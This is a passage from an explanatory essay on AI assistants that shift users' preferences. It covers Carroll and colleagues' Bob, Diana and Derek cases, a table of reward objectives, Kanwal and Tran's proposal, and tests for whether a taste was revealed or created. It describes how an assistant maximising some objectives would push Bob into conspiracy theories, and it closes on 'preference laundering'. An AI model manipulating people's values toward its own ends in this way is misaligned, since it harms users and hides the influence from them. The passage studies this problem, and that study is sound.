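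| Plan | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by the converted Bob | Each round judged by Bob as he is at the time | Both rounds judged by Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone twice | 20 | −200 | 20 | 20 |
| Show him conspiracy theories twice | −200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A system that maximised Bob's final judgement would convert him. One that added up his judgements at the time of each round would leave him alone if there were two rounds, but convert him if there were three, because converting him would then total 100 and leaving him alone 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change of reward function. If the change raises the person's long-run average reward, a system that adds up judgements at the time will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

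### No safe choice of judge

Carroll and colleagues describe a second case, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, that casts doubt on always letting the original self decide. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would accept the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but a rule that uses only the rewards and probabilities has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

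In a third case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then be unhappy and dislike the life. The table shows what an assistant would do under each of eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Influence both, given at least three rounds | Leave him alone |
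| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence both | Push him into poetry until the last round |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave both alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the assistant | Leave both alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how it develops | Leave both alone | Leave him alone |
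| Myopic reward | The person's now, about this round only | Leave both alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | That of one self, which the designers pick | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | That of every possible self, none of which may do worse than with no assistant | Leave both alone | Leave him alone |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD (short for Pareto and "unambiguous desirability") are sure to leave both Bob and Derek alone, but they also withhold the nudge from Diana. They could also rule out much of the help that the assistive bandit recommends. Carroll and colleagues define $\theta$ to include beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards can't separate the two. If an assistant brings durian to someone who expects to hate it but ends up loving it, that person's $\theta$ has changed, so the constrained objective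 would forbid bringing the durian. ParetoUD would forbid it too if the person, before trying durian, would rather not have it. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward, but an assistant can apply that distinction only if it can tell whether a belief or a preference has changed.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence isn't bad and can't be avoided, and that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose that the assistant pursue its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, within limits on how it may change the person. One limit concerns conflict between the person's short-term wants and their deeper values. Another is that the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened when they look back with their final preferences.

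Approval in hindsight isn't enough protection, because the converted Bob would be delighted. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want people's values to stay well informed and safe from manipulation. These requirements could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but someone has to decide what counts as manipulation and how much conflict is acceptable. Their proposal is a sketch that leaves these choices open, and they have not tested it.

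### Telling a discovered liking from an induced one

An observer can't tell from choices alone whether the assistant revealed a preference or created one. Suppose an employee has always asked for soup, which they enjoy on half of days. The assistant brings them curry five times, and from then on they ask for curry on 95% of days. Perhaps they would always have enjoyed curry on 80% of days but had never tried it, or they may at first have enjoyed it on only 30% of days until the five servings raised this to 80%. Every later request is equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay the same however many more lunches the observer sees.

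Familiarity alone can have this kind of effect. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish discovering a preference, as when someone loves their first bite of sushi, from acquiring a taste through repeated exposure. It would help to know how the employee felt about the first curry. If they enjoyed it, the odds of discovery would rise by a factor of $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$. But a liking that develops slowly doesn't prove influence. Chapman and Gneezy point out that skiing often frightens beginners, and that people who learn to ski well may be discovering a preference they already had.

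Real choices are just as ambiguous. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, with 60 comparisons in each of three to five sessions. When the same comparison came up again, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average. About half of the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why a person changed, and also need to ask for reasons. If an assistant had been trying to influence these people, that would have been another possible explanation.

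Varying what people experience would give better evidence. A canteen could randomly assign some employees to start with curry and others with soup, and praise different dishes to different groups. Everyone would need to eat plenty of both, because otherwise people with fixed tastes could also settle on different favourites. One group should get no suggestions, since even suggestions that people ignore can affect what they choose later. If tastes are fixed, the groups should end up ordering curry about equally often. If employees who started with curry or heard it praised keep ordering it more often than the others, the canteen has probably helped create the preference. This experiment measures average effects, so it can't show what happened to any one employee.

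To test whether it created one person's preference, the assistant can bring back earlier options. After a few months of curry, it could serve soup for two weeks and then offer both. If the employee's liking for curry fades during the break, it probably depended on repeated exposure. If it doesn't fade, the test is inconclusive, because an acquired taste can last. The assistant can also ask about the preference in more than one way, as in the casino experiment. Someone who picks the curry but would pay more for the soup may not have a settled preference.

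Another test is to remove the reasons for a choice other than liking it. Chapman and Gneezy suggest that someone who truly likes the taste of coffee would be happy to drink good decaf with nobody watching. An employee who orders curry only because colleagues do, or because the assistant recommends it, might go back to soup when eating alone.

The assistant could also ask for a judgement some weeks later, after it has stopped recommending curry and has told the employee what it did. The delay matters because people can change their preferences while making a decision (Simon et al., 2008). But the converted Bob might still approve years later, so it is better to ask beforehand as well. Someone like Diana may have asked for nudges when she signed up for a personal trainer, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. This could justify treating them differently, but the numbers in the model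 don't include it.

If these tests showed that the assistant had created a taste, it would not necessarily have done anything wrong. Some people deliberately learn to like coffee, and parents try to get their children to like vegetables. *Responsible Personalisation*, a 2026 paper on robots that adapt to their users, suggests that influence may be acceptable if it serves the person's own goals, is transparent, and leaves room for informed refusal. An employee who agreed to try new dishes, knew what they were being served and could always go back to soup has little reason to care whether the assistant revealed or created their taste for curry, but more reason to care if the canteen earns more from curry. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for when a system gradually shifts what people want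 towards its own ends and then appears only to serve their wishes.
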